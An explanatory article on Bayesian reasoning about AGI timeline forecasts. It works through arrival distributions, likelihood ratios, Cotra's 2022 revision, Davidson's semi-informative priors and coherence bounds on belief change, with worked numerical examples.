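# How much a single AI development should change AGI timeline estimates

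## Arrival distributions and the developments that move them

AI timelines are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do the intellectual work people do. Researchers, forecasting groups, survey panels and prediction markets publish these estimates and revise them as new models, test results and company reports come out. Revisions range from a few months to decades. Judging whether a revision is the right size requires an exact record of what the forecaster believed before and after the news.

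### Reading an arrival distribution

A single year leaves out most of what a forecaster thinks. The fuller statement is an arrival distribution: a set of probabilities, one for each possible date, that a stated milestone will have arrived by then. An invented example:

| By the end of | Probability that the milestone has arrived |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% |
| 2032 | 35% |
| 2036 | 50% |
| 2060 | 80% |

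The median date is the date by which the milestone is 50% likely to have arrived, here the end of 2036. Someone with these beliefs also gives it a 10% chance of arriving by 2028 and a 20% chance of not arriving by the end of 2060, so the median is not a prediction that it will arrive in 2036.

Real distributions tend to have this lopsided shape, and some are far more lopsided. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), by three members of the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, the AI Futures Project, gives dates for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers. Eli Lifland put 10% on arrival by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. His 50% date is 31 months after his 10% date, and his 90% date is almost 41 years after his 50% date. Daniel Kokotajlo's distribution for the same event is much narrower,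 with 10% by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030.

The median is also easy to confuse with the mode, the single most likely year. In a lopsided distribution, the mode usually comes earlier. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several newspapers compared the group's old modal year with later figures of a different kind, and so misstated how far its members' forecasts had moved. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out and December 2030 as of January 2026, a delay of about two and a half years. Counting from the 2027 in the title would make the delay look longer.

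### Which milestone

An arrival distribution means little until the forecaster defines the event. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. The AI Futures Project uses narrower events. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the arrival of an Automated Coder as the point when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) must match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Between the two comes full automation of AI research, which requires machines to choose and interpret experiments as well as write the code for them.

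These events can lie years apart. At the start of 2026, Lifland's median was early 2032 for the Automated Coder and January 2035 for TED-AI, so a reader who confused the two would wrongly think his forecasts conflicted by three years. The gap between coding and research has practical causes. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives autonomous agents a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

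Even one person's forecasts can refer to different milestones. The AI Futures Project's history of Kokotajlo's AGI medians draws on a 2018 answer about machines reaching parity with human intelligence, a November 2020 remark about a "point of no return", and a 2023 estimate for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. The series is good enough to show the direction of his views, but less reliable for measuring how many years he moved between any two entries.

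Two forecasters who agree about everything technical can still give different distributions if one allows for regulation and the other rules it out. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project specified that its forecasts assume development as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown, and admitted that it had been unclear about this before.

### Three ways to state the size of an update

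Once the milestone is fixed, there are three common ways to measure how far a forecast has moved: the shift in the median arrival date, in years; the change in the probability of arrival by a chosen date, in percentage points; and the change in the log-odds of arrival by that date. The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that the milestone arrives by the date divided by the probability that it does not. Forecasters who think in terms of Bayes' rule like log-odds because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale, each contributing the logarithm of its likelihood ratio (how probable the evidence is under one hypothesis, divided by how probable it is under another).

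Suppose disappointing news leads the forecaster in the invented example to take 5 points off every row.

| By the end of | Before | After | Change in points | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 5% | −5 | −0.75 |
| 2032 | 35% | 30% | −5 | −0.23 |
| 2036 | 50% | 45% | −5 | −0.20 |
| 2060 | 80% | 75% | −5 | −0.29 |

The update is 5 percentage points at every date, but in log-odds it is almost four times as large at 2028 as at 2036, because 5 points is half the probability the forecaster had assigned to the earlier date.

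The new median falls where the old table stood at 55%. The old table gains only 30 points between 2036 and 2060, or 1.25 points a year if they are spread evenly, so the 5-point change moves the median four years, from 2036 to 2040. Encouraging news that added 5 points to each row would have brought the median forward by only sixteen months, because probability builds up three times as fast just before 2036 as it does just after. When the curve is flat around the median, a small change in probability moves the date a lot, and it usually takes a smaller change to move the median later than to move it earlier by the same number of years. A member of the AI Futures Project, asked how much a further year of data would narrow the forecast, replied that apparent delays might leave the group less confident than before, because the uncertainty then spreads over more years in the right-hand tail.

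The size of a real update also depends on the unit used to measure it. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its author's probability of full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. The drop was 10 points (0.64 in log-odds) for the nearer date and 5 points (0.20) for the farther one. The median moved from the start of 2033 to a later date that the post does not give. If probability kept accumulating after 2033 at the average pace of the previous four years, the delay was about eight months. If the tail was as thin as the one in the invented example, the delay was four years. Both delays fit the two stated probabilities, so a headline about the median could make the update look minor or major.

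### Two yardsticks of progress

Much of the news that moves these distributions comes as a number on one of two scales. One is the time horizon, measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. It also publishes a horizon for 80% success, which is always shorter for the same model.

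A model with an eight-hour horizon may still be unable to take over a person's working day. METR's tasks are mostly well-specified software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) points out that the people METR times are new to each codebase, and that someone who knew it well might need far less time, perhaps a tenth as much in some cases. He also reports METR's rule of thumb that, among tasks of a length at which a model succeeds half the time, it always completes about a third, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. More attempts help only with the middle group.

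Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further, arguing that benchmark horizons badly overstate what the same systems manage in ordinary, messy work. Some evidence supports this. Wiblin reports that by mid-2026 the best models often completed METR-style tasks that take humans 12 to 24 hours. Yet in October OpenAI put its agents' success rate at 46% on its own research tasks of two to four hours. The two figures come from different tasks and scoring methods, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of the overstatement. But it is wide enough that a forecaster has to decide which kind of task the milestone requires before reading a date off METR's chart.

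The other scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI. It combines results from about 40 benchmarks in many fields into one score per model, so that models can be compared over long periods. Any single benchmark is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones, but overlapping benchmarks let Epoch place both on one scale. A point on the index has no everyday meaning, so what matters is the difference between two scores. The AI Futures Project put the frontier at 161 in August 2026, and in its forecasting model each tenfold increase in training compute adds a constant number of points. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index for its Claude models. Because the ECI averages over many fields, progress in coding alone affects it less than it affects the time horizon, but the averaging also makes the ECI harder to tie to a particular milestone.

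### Developments that prompted revisions

- May 2020: OpenAI describes GPT-3, a language model that picks up many text tasks from a few examples.
- April and May 2022: Google's PaLM, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 and DeepMind's Gato appear within weeks of each other.
- November 2022: OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- September and December 2024: OpenAI previews o1 and then announces o3, models trained to reason at length before they answer.
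- August 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5.
- November 2025: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5, and many programmers begin to hand whole projects to coding agents.
- April 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, which it had been using internally since February.
- September 2026: OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, suggests that people may look back on it as the moment AGI arrived, a claim that outside researchers dispute in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.
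- November 2026: METR publishes *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which puts the company's recent progress at about twice its historical rate.

A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, is a possible later entry. In late November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz credited the proof to Claude and Levent Alpoge in *AI #196*.

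The link between an item on this list and a particular revision is often weak. It is fairly clear for Lifland's 2022 revision. That July he wrote that he and the forecasting crowd had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, tests of competition mathematics and general academic knowledge, and he gave a median of about 2050, down from 2060. His next recorded median, in January 2024, was 2038. He says he forgets exactly why he changed it, but that the reason was probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4. Kokotajlo's median fell from 2029 to 2027 around the time of ChatGPT, but he also joined OpenAI that year and may have seen evidence there that wasn't public.

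The list was also chosen in hindsight. Most releases don't change anyone's distribution enough to be worth recording. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models from four companies between 9 and 18 November alone. Anyone who looks only at the memorable ones will overestimate how much a typical release should matter.

### Too much and too little

A forecaster can make two opposite errors with such a stream of news. One is to overreact to a single event, and GPT-5 is the usual example. By Wiblin's account, the model was right on the existing trend, but the public took it for a flop, part of a swing in opinion that reversed within months. One reader of the Redwood Research post asked whether its author had relied too heavily on one release, given that OpenAI might have been aiming for a model that was cheap to run. The objection is fair to the post's title but less fair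 to its argument. At the start of 2025, the author had thought unusually fast progress was quite plausible, perhaps reaching an eight-hour time horizon by August. That progress did not happen, which is evidence even if GPT-5 was ordinary by itself.

The other error is to underreact to a steady trend. No particular day stands out as the time to revise, so a forecaster can fall behind the trend without ignoring any news. Lifland's 2022 admission and Wiblin's account of Claude Opus 4.5 both describe this. The model surprised Wiblin, although as far as he could tell, nobody had removed any of the supposed obstacles to useful agents, and the improvement had come from continuing to add compute and training.

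METR's November 2026 assessment shows how hard it can be to tell the two errors apart. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took it to imply that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines of the group, had at that time given a 50% chance of a fully automated AI researcher before 2029. In the update, all of them thought it likely to come in 2027, and they named METR's assessment as the largest single reason.

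Zvi Mowshowitz hardly changed his estimate. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he argued that the companies had been saying as much for months, and that anyone who now needed a major update had misjudged the matter earlier. In his view, the jump was a late response to an existing trend. He may be right, but surprise alone does not prove it, since a well-calibrated forecaster will still see 4% events happen about one time in twenty-five. The jump may also have been too large. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The revision would look the same whether it was overdue or excessive. Deciding between the two requires estimating how likely METR's findings would have been if full automation of AI research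 were still many years away.

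## Likelihood ratios: how much one development should count

The AI Futures Project's earlier forecasts gave at most a 4% chance to the speed-up implied by METR's November assessment, but that figure alone does not determine how much timeline estimates should change. Suppose the finding had a 6% chance of appearing if full automation of AI research was near, and a 2% chance if it was far off. It would then favour the near date by three to one. If the chance was 4% in both cases, the finding would be just as surprising but would favour neither date.

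### The odds form of Bayes' rule

Call the hypothesis that the milestone arrives soon S, the hypothesis that it arrives late L, and the observation E. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis after the observation:

P(S given E) = P(E given S) × P(S) / P(E)

P(L given E) = P(E given L) × P(L) / P(E)

P(E), the overall probability of the observation, appears in both lines, so dividing the first by the second removes it:

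P(S given E) / P(L given E) = [P(S) / P(L)] × [P(E given S) / P(E given L)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a forecaster gives the short-timeline hypothesis a probability of 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A development then occurs that had a probability of 0.6 under short timelines and 0.4 under long ones. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, and multiplying the odds by it gives 0.375, which is a probability of 0.375/1.375, or about 27%. Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 possible worlds, 200 have short timelines and 800 have long ones. The development occurs in 120 of the first group and 320 of the second, so short timelines make up 120 of the 440 worlds where it occurs, or about 27%.

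| Likelihood ratio | Odds after a 20% prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.275 | 22% |
| 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 43% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 71% |

The number of percentage points a likelihood ratio adds depends on the prior. A ratio of 3 raises a prior of 20% by 23 points, a prior of 80% by 12, and a prior of 2% by 4. An ideal reasoner reaches the same estimate regardless of the order in which the evidence arrives. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses that ideal as a benchmark for how people revise their opinions of AI systems they work with.

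The forecaster still has to convert the probability of a hypothesis into a probability for a date. Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2032 if timelines are short and a 10% chance if they are long. An observation that raises the probability of short timelines from 20% to 27% then raises the probability of arrival by 2032 from 24% to 29%. The second increase is five points rather than seven because arrival by 2032 is neither certain under short timelines nor ruled out under long ones.

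### Impressive results with weak ratios

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2022) estimated in advance how much one AI development would change his forecast. He gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a six-problem contest for school students. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, gave it a 16% chance. Christiano said a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI (TAI) by 2040 from 25% to 40%. TAI is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

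In odds, that is a move from 1:3 to 2:3, a likelihood ratio of 2. That move and the 8% together imply that gold had about a 13% chance in worlds with TAI by 2040 and about a 6% chance in the others.

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced experimental models that had each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. By then a ratio of 2 was too high for anyone who had kept up with the field. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) supports this with difficulty ratings from the US team's coach. The five solved problems were rated between 5 and 25, and Google's Deep Think had already solved one rated 30 in May, and its AlphaProof one rated 40 the year before. The sixth problem was rated 50, and no system solved it. A score of five out of six was therefore likely whether AI mathematics was advancing slowly or fairly fast. Epoch AI did see progress in reliability, since each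 model had only one submission and left no logical gaps.

The medal had become much less surprising since 2022. Suppose someone with Christiano's other views had raised the chance of gold to 70% by the eve of the contest. Their estimate for TAI by 2040 would end at 40% with a gold medal and, by Christiano's numbers, at 24% without one, so it should already have been 35% before the contest (0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 24%). The medal would then have added only five points, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

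A result can also be uninformative because there is an easy way to get it. In the discussion under Christiano's post, a former jury member of a similar contest pointed out that specialised solvers with no general ability might have solved the five easiest problems of 2015. A medal won that way could be almost as likely if AGI is fifty years away as if it is near. The result should shift the odds only to the extent that it was less likely under long timelines than under short ones, and the contest's prestige has little to do with that difference.

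### Averages over many scenarios

Estimating the two probabilities is the difficult part, because "short timelines" and "long timelines" each cover many detailed scenarios that can differ widely about what happens next year. The likelihood under each heading is the average of the observation's probability in those scenarios, weighted by how probable each scenario is under that heading. The table below shows this calculation with invented numbers for one possible observation, that agents complete week-long software projects by the end of next year.

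| Hypothesis | Scenario | Weight within the hypothesis | Chance of the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | More computing power steadily brings more ability | 50% | 0.70 |
| Short | Progress looks ordinary until AI research automates itself | 30% | 0.40 |
| Short | A new training method takes over | 20% | 0.65 |
| Long | Progress stalls within two years | 30% | 0.10 |
| Long | Test scores keep rising, but messy work resists automation | 50% | 0.60 |
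| Long | Regulation or chip shortages slow everything down | 20% | 0.35 |

The averages are 0.60 and 0.40, which again gives a ratio of 1.5. But the ratio depends heavily on why a forecaster expects long timelines. If the only reason is a coming stall, the observation had a 0.10 chance under L, the ratio is 6, and a prior of 20% becomes 60%. If the only reason is that messy work resists automation, the ratio is 1 and the forecaster should stay at 20%. Two forecasters who agree on every number in the last column and start from the same prior can therefore end up 40 percentage points apart after the same news, without either making a mistake.

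The observation also changes the weights of the scenarios in each bundle. The stall scenario falls from 30% of the long-timeline bundle to under 8%, and the messy-work scenario rises to 75%. A second result of the same kind would therefore have a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, so multiplying by 1.5 again would count some of the evidence twice.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a real example of this ambiguity. Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, have stayed consistent. This consistency is evidence against sudden jumps in ability but fits steady progress driven by scale, and some people expect AGI soon by each of those routes. According to the review, the most informative evidence will probably come from training runs costing $10 billion or more. A clear stall at that scale would be hard to reconcile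 with the steady-scaling scenario, so it could have a strong likelihood ratio even though it would not be dramatic news.

### Cotra's revision of 2022

Few forecasters publish likelihood ratios alongside their revisions, but Ajeya Cotra did in 2022, when she compared her new probabilities with those from her 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. That report, usually called Bio Anchors, estimated how much computation transformative AI would need, mainly by analogy with the human brain, and when developers could afford it.

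| TAI by | 2020 | 2022 | Odds before | Odds after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 15% | 35% | 0.18 | 0.54 | about 3 |
| 2050 | 50% | 60% | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.5 |

Her median moved from about 2050 to about 2040.

The same evidence gives two ratios because the two dates divide the possible futures differently. The first row compares arrival by 2036 with everything later, while the second also counts arrival from 2037 to 2050 as early. Her probability of arrival by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, but her probability of arrival from 2037 to 2050 fell from 35% to 25%, and later or never fell from 50% to 40%. The second row combines the first period's gain with the second period's loss, so its ratio is only 1.5.

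Oddly, the middle period kept 71% of its old probability while the last period kept 80%. Taken literally, this means that what Cotra had learned was slightly more likely if TAI comes after 2050 than if it comes between 2037 and 2050. Readers at the time noticed a related pattern: her probability rose by 3.75 points a year up to 2040 but by only 1 point a year in the following decade. She answered that spending on training could not keep growing so fast after 2040 unless TAI had arrived, but conceded that her numbers would probably shift if she thought about them more. Ratios computed from such rough numbers are also rough. For example, the ratio for TAI by 2036 would have been 2.4 if she had put the probability at 30%.

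Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance:

- Automating most machine learning research and engineering might be enough to transform the world, where she had earlier pictured a model that could do almost all remote work, scientific research included.
- The first transformative models might not need to learn new skills efficiently, which made cheaper kinds of training more plausible.
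- She gave explicit weight to a scaled-up language model as a route to TAI.
- She allowed for profits and partly automated research to speed up further progress.
- Deep learning had continued to scale. She had already given that premise 80%, so it was a modest update.
- Progress on some benchmarks had been notably faster than forecasters predicted.
- Her figure for the computation a dollar bought in 2020 had been almost ten times too low.

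She also had reasons to move the other way, though she judged them much weaker. Under the newer scaling results, a model of a given size needed more training data than she had assumed, and companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into useful products.

Most of the reasons at the top of the list came from rethinking the problem, and Cotra acknowledged that her ratio of 3 covered both observations and "logical updates from thinking more". Strictly, Bayes' rule doesn't cover logical updates, because it assumes an ideal reasoner who already knows everything that follows from their beliefs. Real people don't, so a good argument can justifiably change their estimates. But the size of that change doesn't show how much a new model should change anyone's estimate.

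Even if events accounted for the whole ratio, it would reflect two years of them, including PaLM, DALL-E 2 and Gato. Spread evenly over eight quarters, a ratio of 3 is about 1.15 per quarter, which would raise a probability of 20% to 22%. A single release could justify a larger update than an average quarter, but anyone who triples their odds after one launch is claiming to have learned as much from it as Cotra did from two years of results and reflection.

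### A year without AGI

On most days, the only new evidence about AGI timelines is that AGI has not arrived. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, works out how much this should change timeline estimates. He imagines someone isolated since 1956, when the field of AI research began, who learns each year only how much effort has gone into the field and that AGI does not exist yet.

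The simplest model for such a person is Laplace's rule of succession. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at the start that every value of that chance is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(n + 2), as if the person had begun with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Sixty-four failures by the end of 2020 give a 1/66 chance for 2021 and about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. The problem with the rule is that its early estimates are too high. In 1956, it would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years.

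Davidson keeps the method and changes the starting point. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success in the first year. The number of virtual successes, v, measures how firmly the person holds that opinion. Together they amount to having seen v successes in vN imaginary trials. After n real failures, successes make up v out of vN + n trials, so the chance for the next year is

v / (vN + n) = 1 / (N + n/v)

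Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2 and v = 1. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), the probability of success on the first trial is 1/100. After a hundred failures, the probability falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten.

To choose N, Davidson looked at other long projects. Eleven ambitious goals took scientific fields a median of 75 years to reach, and a notable unsolved mathematical conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. With one virtual success, he settled on a central value of 1/300 and a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He called all the arguments for these numbers fairly weak.

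With the central values, the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/364. After an uneventful 2021, the chance for 2022 was 1/365. The probability of AGI by 2036 fell from 4.22% to 3.96%, nearly all because one fewer year remained. Learning that AGI is a little harder than expected accounts for about a hundredth of a percentage point of the drop. The uneventful year has a likelihood ratio of about 0.93 for arrival by 2036.

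The ratio is that close to 1 because the model spreads its probability thinly over many years. Suppose someone instead gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving in the next four years, spread evenly. If the first year passes without AGI, the probability for the same deadline falls to 33%, a likelihood ratio of 0.75. A year without AGI is weak evidence against AGI within decades, but it is substantial evidence against a forecast that gave that year a 10% chance.

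Davidson also ran the model with growth in computing power as the measure of effort. A year of rapid growth then counts as many trials, so a failure that year is stronger evidence that AGI is hard, but future years of rapid growth also offer more chances of success. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4% to 15%, and after weighing several versions of the model he settled on 8%. The model deliberately leaves out how capable current systems are. Davidson listed this as a weakness, and forecasters have much better evidence about capabilities now than they did in 2021. The model is more useful today for estimating how much the passage of time without AGI should change a forecast than for predicting when AGI will arrive.

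### A procedure

Researchers who reconstruct the causes of a single political event from documents and interviews also have to weigh evidence that doesn't come as a data set. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* gives them step-by-step guidelines. A similar routine works for AI news. Suppose a forecaster thinks short timelines are 20% likely, and a company announces that its new agent can run month-long research projects unaided.

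1. State the hypotheses so that they exclude each other and leave nothing out, for example "full automation of AI research before 2030" and "in 2030 or later, or never".
2. Write down what to expect under each one, if possible before the news arrives.
3. Estimate the probability of the development under each hypothesis. Say that a real ability of this kind had a chance of 0.6 under the first and 0.2 under the second, a ratio of 3.
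4. Discount for measurement error and selective reporting.
5. Multiply the prior odds by the discounted ratio and convert the result back into a probability.

The second step guards against hindsight, since almost anything can seem expected after it happens. *AI 2027* put its predictions in writing, so *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* could compare its text and numbers with what happened. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit for stating a date but regretted that the company had made no intermediate predictions. It then tried to supply them by working out what the period up to 2027 would have to look like if Anthropic was right. Without intermediate predictions, a short-timeline forecast cannot be tested until its deadline.

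People often misjudge how strong a signal is, and in the third step their current forecast can influence the estimate. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system in which a language model estimates the likelihoods. The system removes the running probability from the summary the model sees, so the old answer cannot affect the new ratio. A person can do something similar by estimating both likelihoods before looking up their last forecast. The system can also shrink each ratio towards 1, because multiplying the full ratios for dependent evidence counts the same information more than once.

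The fourth step often matters most. The forecaster in the example has seen only an announcement of the ability. Suppose the company would make the announcement with probability 0.9 if the ability was real, and with probability 0.3 if it was not, because of a flawed test or a lucky run. The probability of the announcement is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66 under short timelines and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42 under long timelines. The likelihood ratio drops from 3 to about 1.6, and the posterior from 43% to 28%.

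Selective reporting can remove most of the evidence's remaining weight. If the company tried ten demonstrations, each with a 10% chance of looking impressive by luck, it had a 65% chance of getting at least one impressive result to announce without any real advance. Replacing 0.3 with 0.65 gives a likelihood ratio of 1.14, which raises the forecaster's probability from 20% to 22%.

### Are the numbers invented?

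Nobody measured the 0.6, the 0.2 or the 0.3, and they can't be checked against frequencies because there is no record of past worlds in which AGI came early or late. A forecaster who has already decided on 40% can also choose likelihoods that produce it. This objection deserves an answer, although Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* lists a blunter version, that probabilities are meaningless and only hide ignorance, among the bad criticisms that every forecast of this kind attracts.

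In *A Seminal Achievement*, a review of a book on Bayesian methods for qualitative research, Bennett (2022) reports a colleague's reply that researchers had to make these judgments anyway, and that Bayesian analysis makes them transparent and more reliable. The claim about transparency is easier to defend, because every revision implies a ratio, whether or not the forecaster computed one. Going from 20% to 60% after a launch implies a ratio of 6. Redwood Research's cut from 25% to 15% for early 2029 implies a ratio of about 0.53, meaning that the evidence of 2025 was roughly half as likely if automation was coming by then as if it wasn't. Other people can dispute that claim directly, usually by questioning one of the two likelihoods or the scenarios behind them.

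Greater reliability is harder to show, but varying the inputs helps. If the 0.6 in the first example ranges from 0.5 to 0.7, and the 0.4 from 0.3 to 0.5, the likelihood ratio ranges from 1 to 2.3 and the posterior from 20% to 37%. That range is wide, but it excludes 60%. If a decision would be the same anywhere in that range, using invented inputs does no harm.

A test of this kind covers only the inputs that someone thinks to vary and the ranges they try. Cotra's 2020 report came with tools for changing its assumptions, but its model still gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as those now common. According to Astral Codex Ten, the main mistake was the rate at which better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for training. Cotra had assumed about 30% improvement a year, and later data put it at about 200%. With smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective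 computing power grew 3.6-fold a year in the model but 10.7-fold in reality. Rerunning an updated version of the model with the later figures gives AGI in about 2030. Critics could trace the failure to that input because Cotra had written the number down, named the one paper it mostly came from, and said that it was the part of the model she had spent least time on.

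## What coherent belief change looks like over time

Unlike Cotra, most forecasters publish only their result, as a probability or a date that changes every few months. Readers can still learn something from a record of these changes, because Bayes' rule limits how a probability can move over time, whatever the news is.

### Today's probability is an average of later ones

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and a company is about to finish an unusually large training run. The forecaster thinks the new model has an 80% chance of being good, which would raise their estimate to 24%, and a 20% chance of being a disappointment, which would lower it to 4%. The average of the two later estimates, weighted by their chances, is the present one:

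0.8 × 24% + 0.2 × 4% = 20%

The two sides have to match, which can be shown by counting possible worlds. AGI arrives by 2030 in 200 of 1,000 worlds. The model is good in 800 worlds, and AGI arrives by 2030 in 192 of those. The model disappoints in the other 200, and AGI arrives by 2030 in 8 of those. The forecaster learns which group they are in by seeing the model, but this doesn't change the total of 200 worlds where AGI arrives by 2030.

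A coherent forecaster's probabilities are a martingale, meaning that their expected future value always equals their present value. If the forecaster would really go to 30% after a good model, their average probability after the run would be 24.8%, so they should already hold 24.8% before the run finishes. The 35% estimate for the eve of the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad came from the same calculation.

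A coherent forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of their next change. The forecaster above is 80% sure that theirs will be upwards, but they shouldn't raise the estimate now, because a 20% chance of falling 16 points exactly offsets an 80% chance of rising 4. Joe Carlsmith, who has written about AI risk for Open Philanthropy, explained this in a 2023 essay with the extreme case of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. They are also 99% sure that they are about to become more confident. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026*, which charts the dated forecasts of well-known people in AI, includes the mistaken remark that "Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update".

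Carlsmith thinks that people should usually expect evidence to move them towards what they already find likely. Someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 5% chance should usually expect that number to fall. But he describes an exception, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. A boat is heading down a river that has an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down will say so. The passenger's chance of dying is 8%, and they are 80% sure that it will soon rise to 10%, even though they will probably survive.

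### How large a rise to expect

Carlsmith's bounds follow from the same averaging. A coherent person should never think it more than 50% likely that their probability will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will ever rise tenfold. In general, the chance that it will ever reach x times its present value is at most 1/x. His essay is about the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, but the bounds hold for any probability, including the probability that AGI arrives by a given date.

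For a forecaster who gives 5% to AGI by 2030, they work out as follows:

| Later probability of AGI by 2030 | Highest coherent chance of ever reaching it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 5% |

If the forecaster gave a 15% chance of reaching 50%, that outcome alone would contribute 7.5 percentage points to the average, which is more than 5%.

The bounds can be used to test a present estimate against an imagined future one. Suppose the forecaster, now at 5%, would go to 15% on seeing an agent complete a month-long research project. To be coherent, they must give such an agent at most a one in three chance of appearing before the deadline. If they think it is more likely than not to appear by then, they should either raise the 5% now or explain why seeing the agent would leave them below 10%.

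Falls are much less restricted when the probability is low. For 5% to halve, the probability that AGI does not arrive by 2030 only has to rise from 95% to 97.5%, and the chance of that happening can be as high as 97%. A forecaster at 5% can therefore be almost certain that their estimate will fall, but can't be almost certain that it will rise much.

In a 2021 report, Carlsmith put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and he more than doubled it soon afterwards. Under his own bounds, he should have thought an increase that large less than 50% likely. He suspects that the first number was too low, and he warns against holding a new estimate down to make an old one look coherent. The bounds also assume that forecasters trust their later judgment, so they don't require anyone to adopt now a future gut reaction that they expect to be mistaken.

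### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a test for a whole series of belief changes. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in probability. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability, so it is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. They prove that a coherent person's expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in their uncertainty.

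The proof is short. For a single change from p to q,

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. The right side averages zero because probabilities are a martingale, so q equals p on average. Adding up the steps gives the theorem for any number of changes. No uncertainty remains once the answer is known, so the expected total movement by then equals the uncertainty at the start.

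Their simplest example has two fair coins, tossed one after the other, and an observer who states the probability that both will land heads.

| Coins | Observer's probability | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.0625 |

The four results are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875. The initial uncertainty was 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 0.1875.

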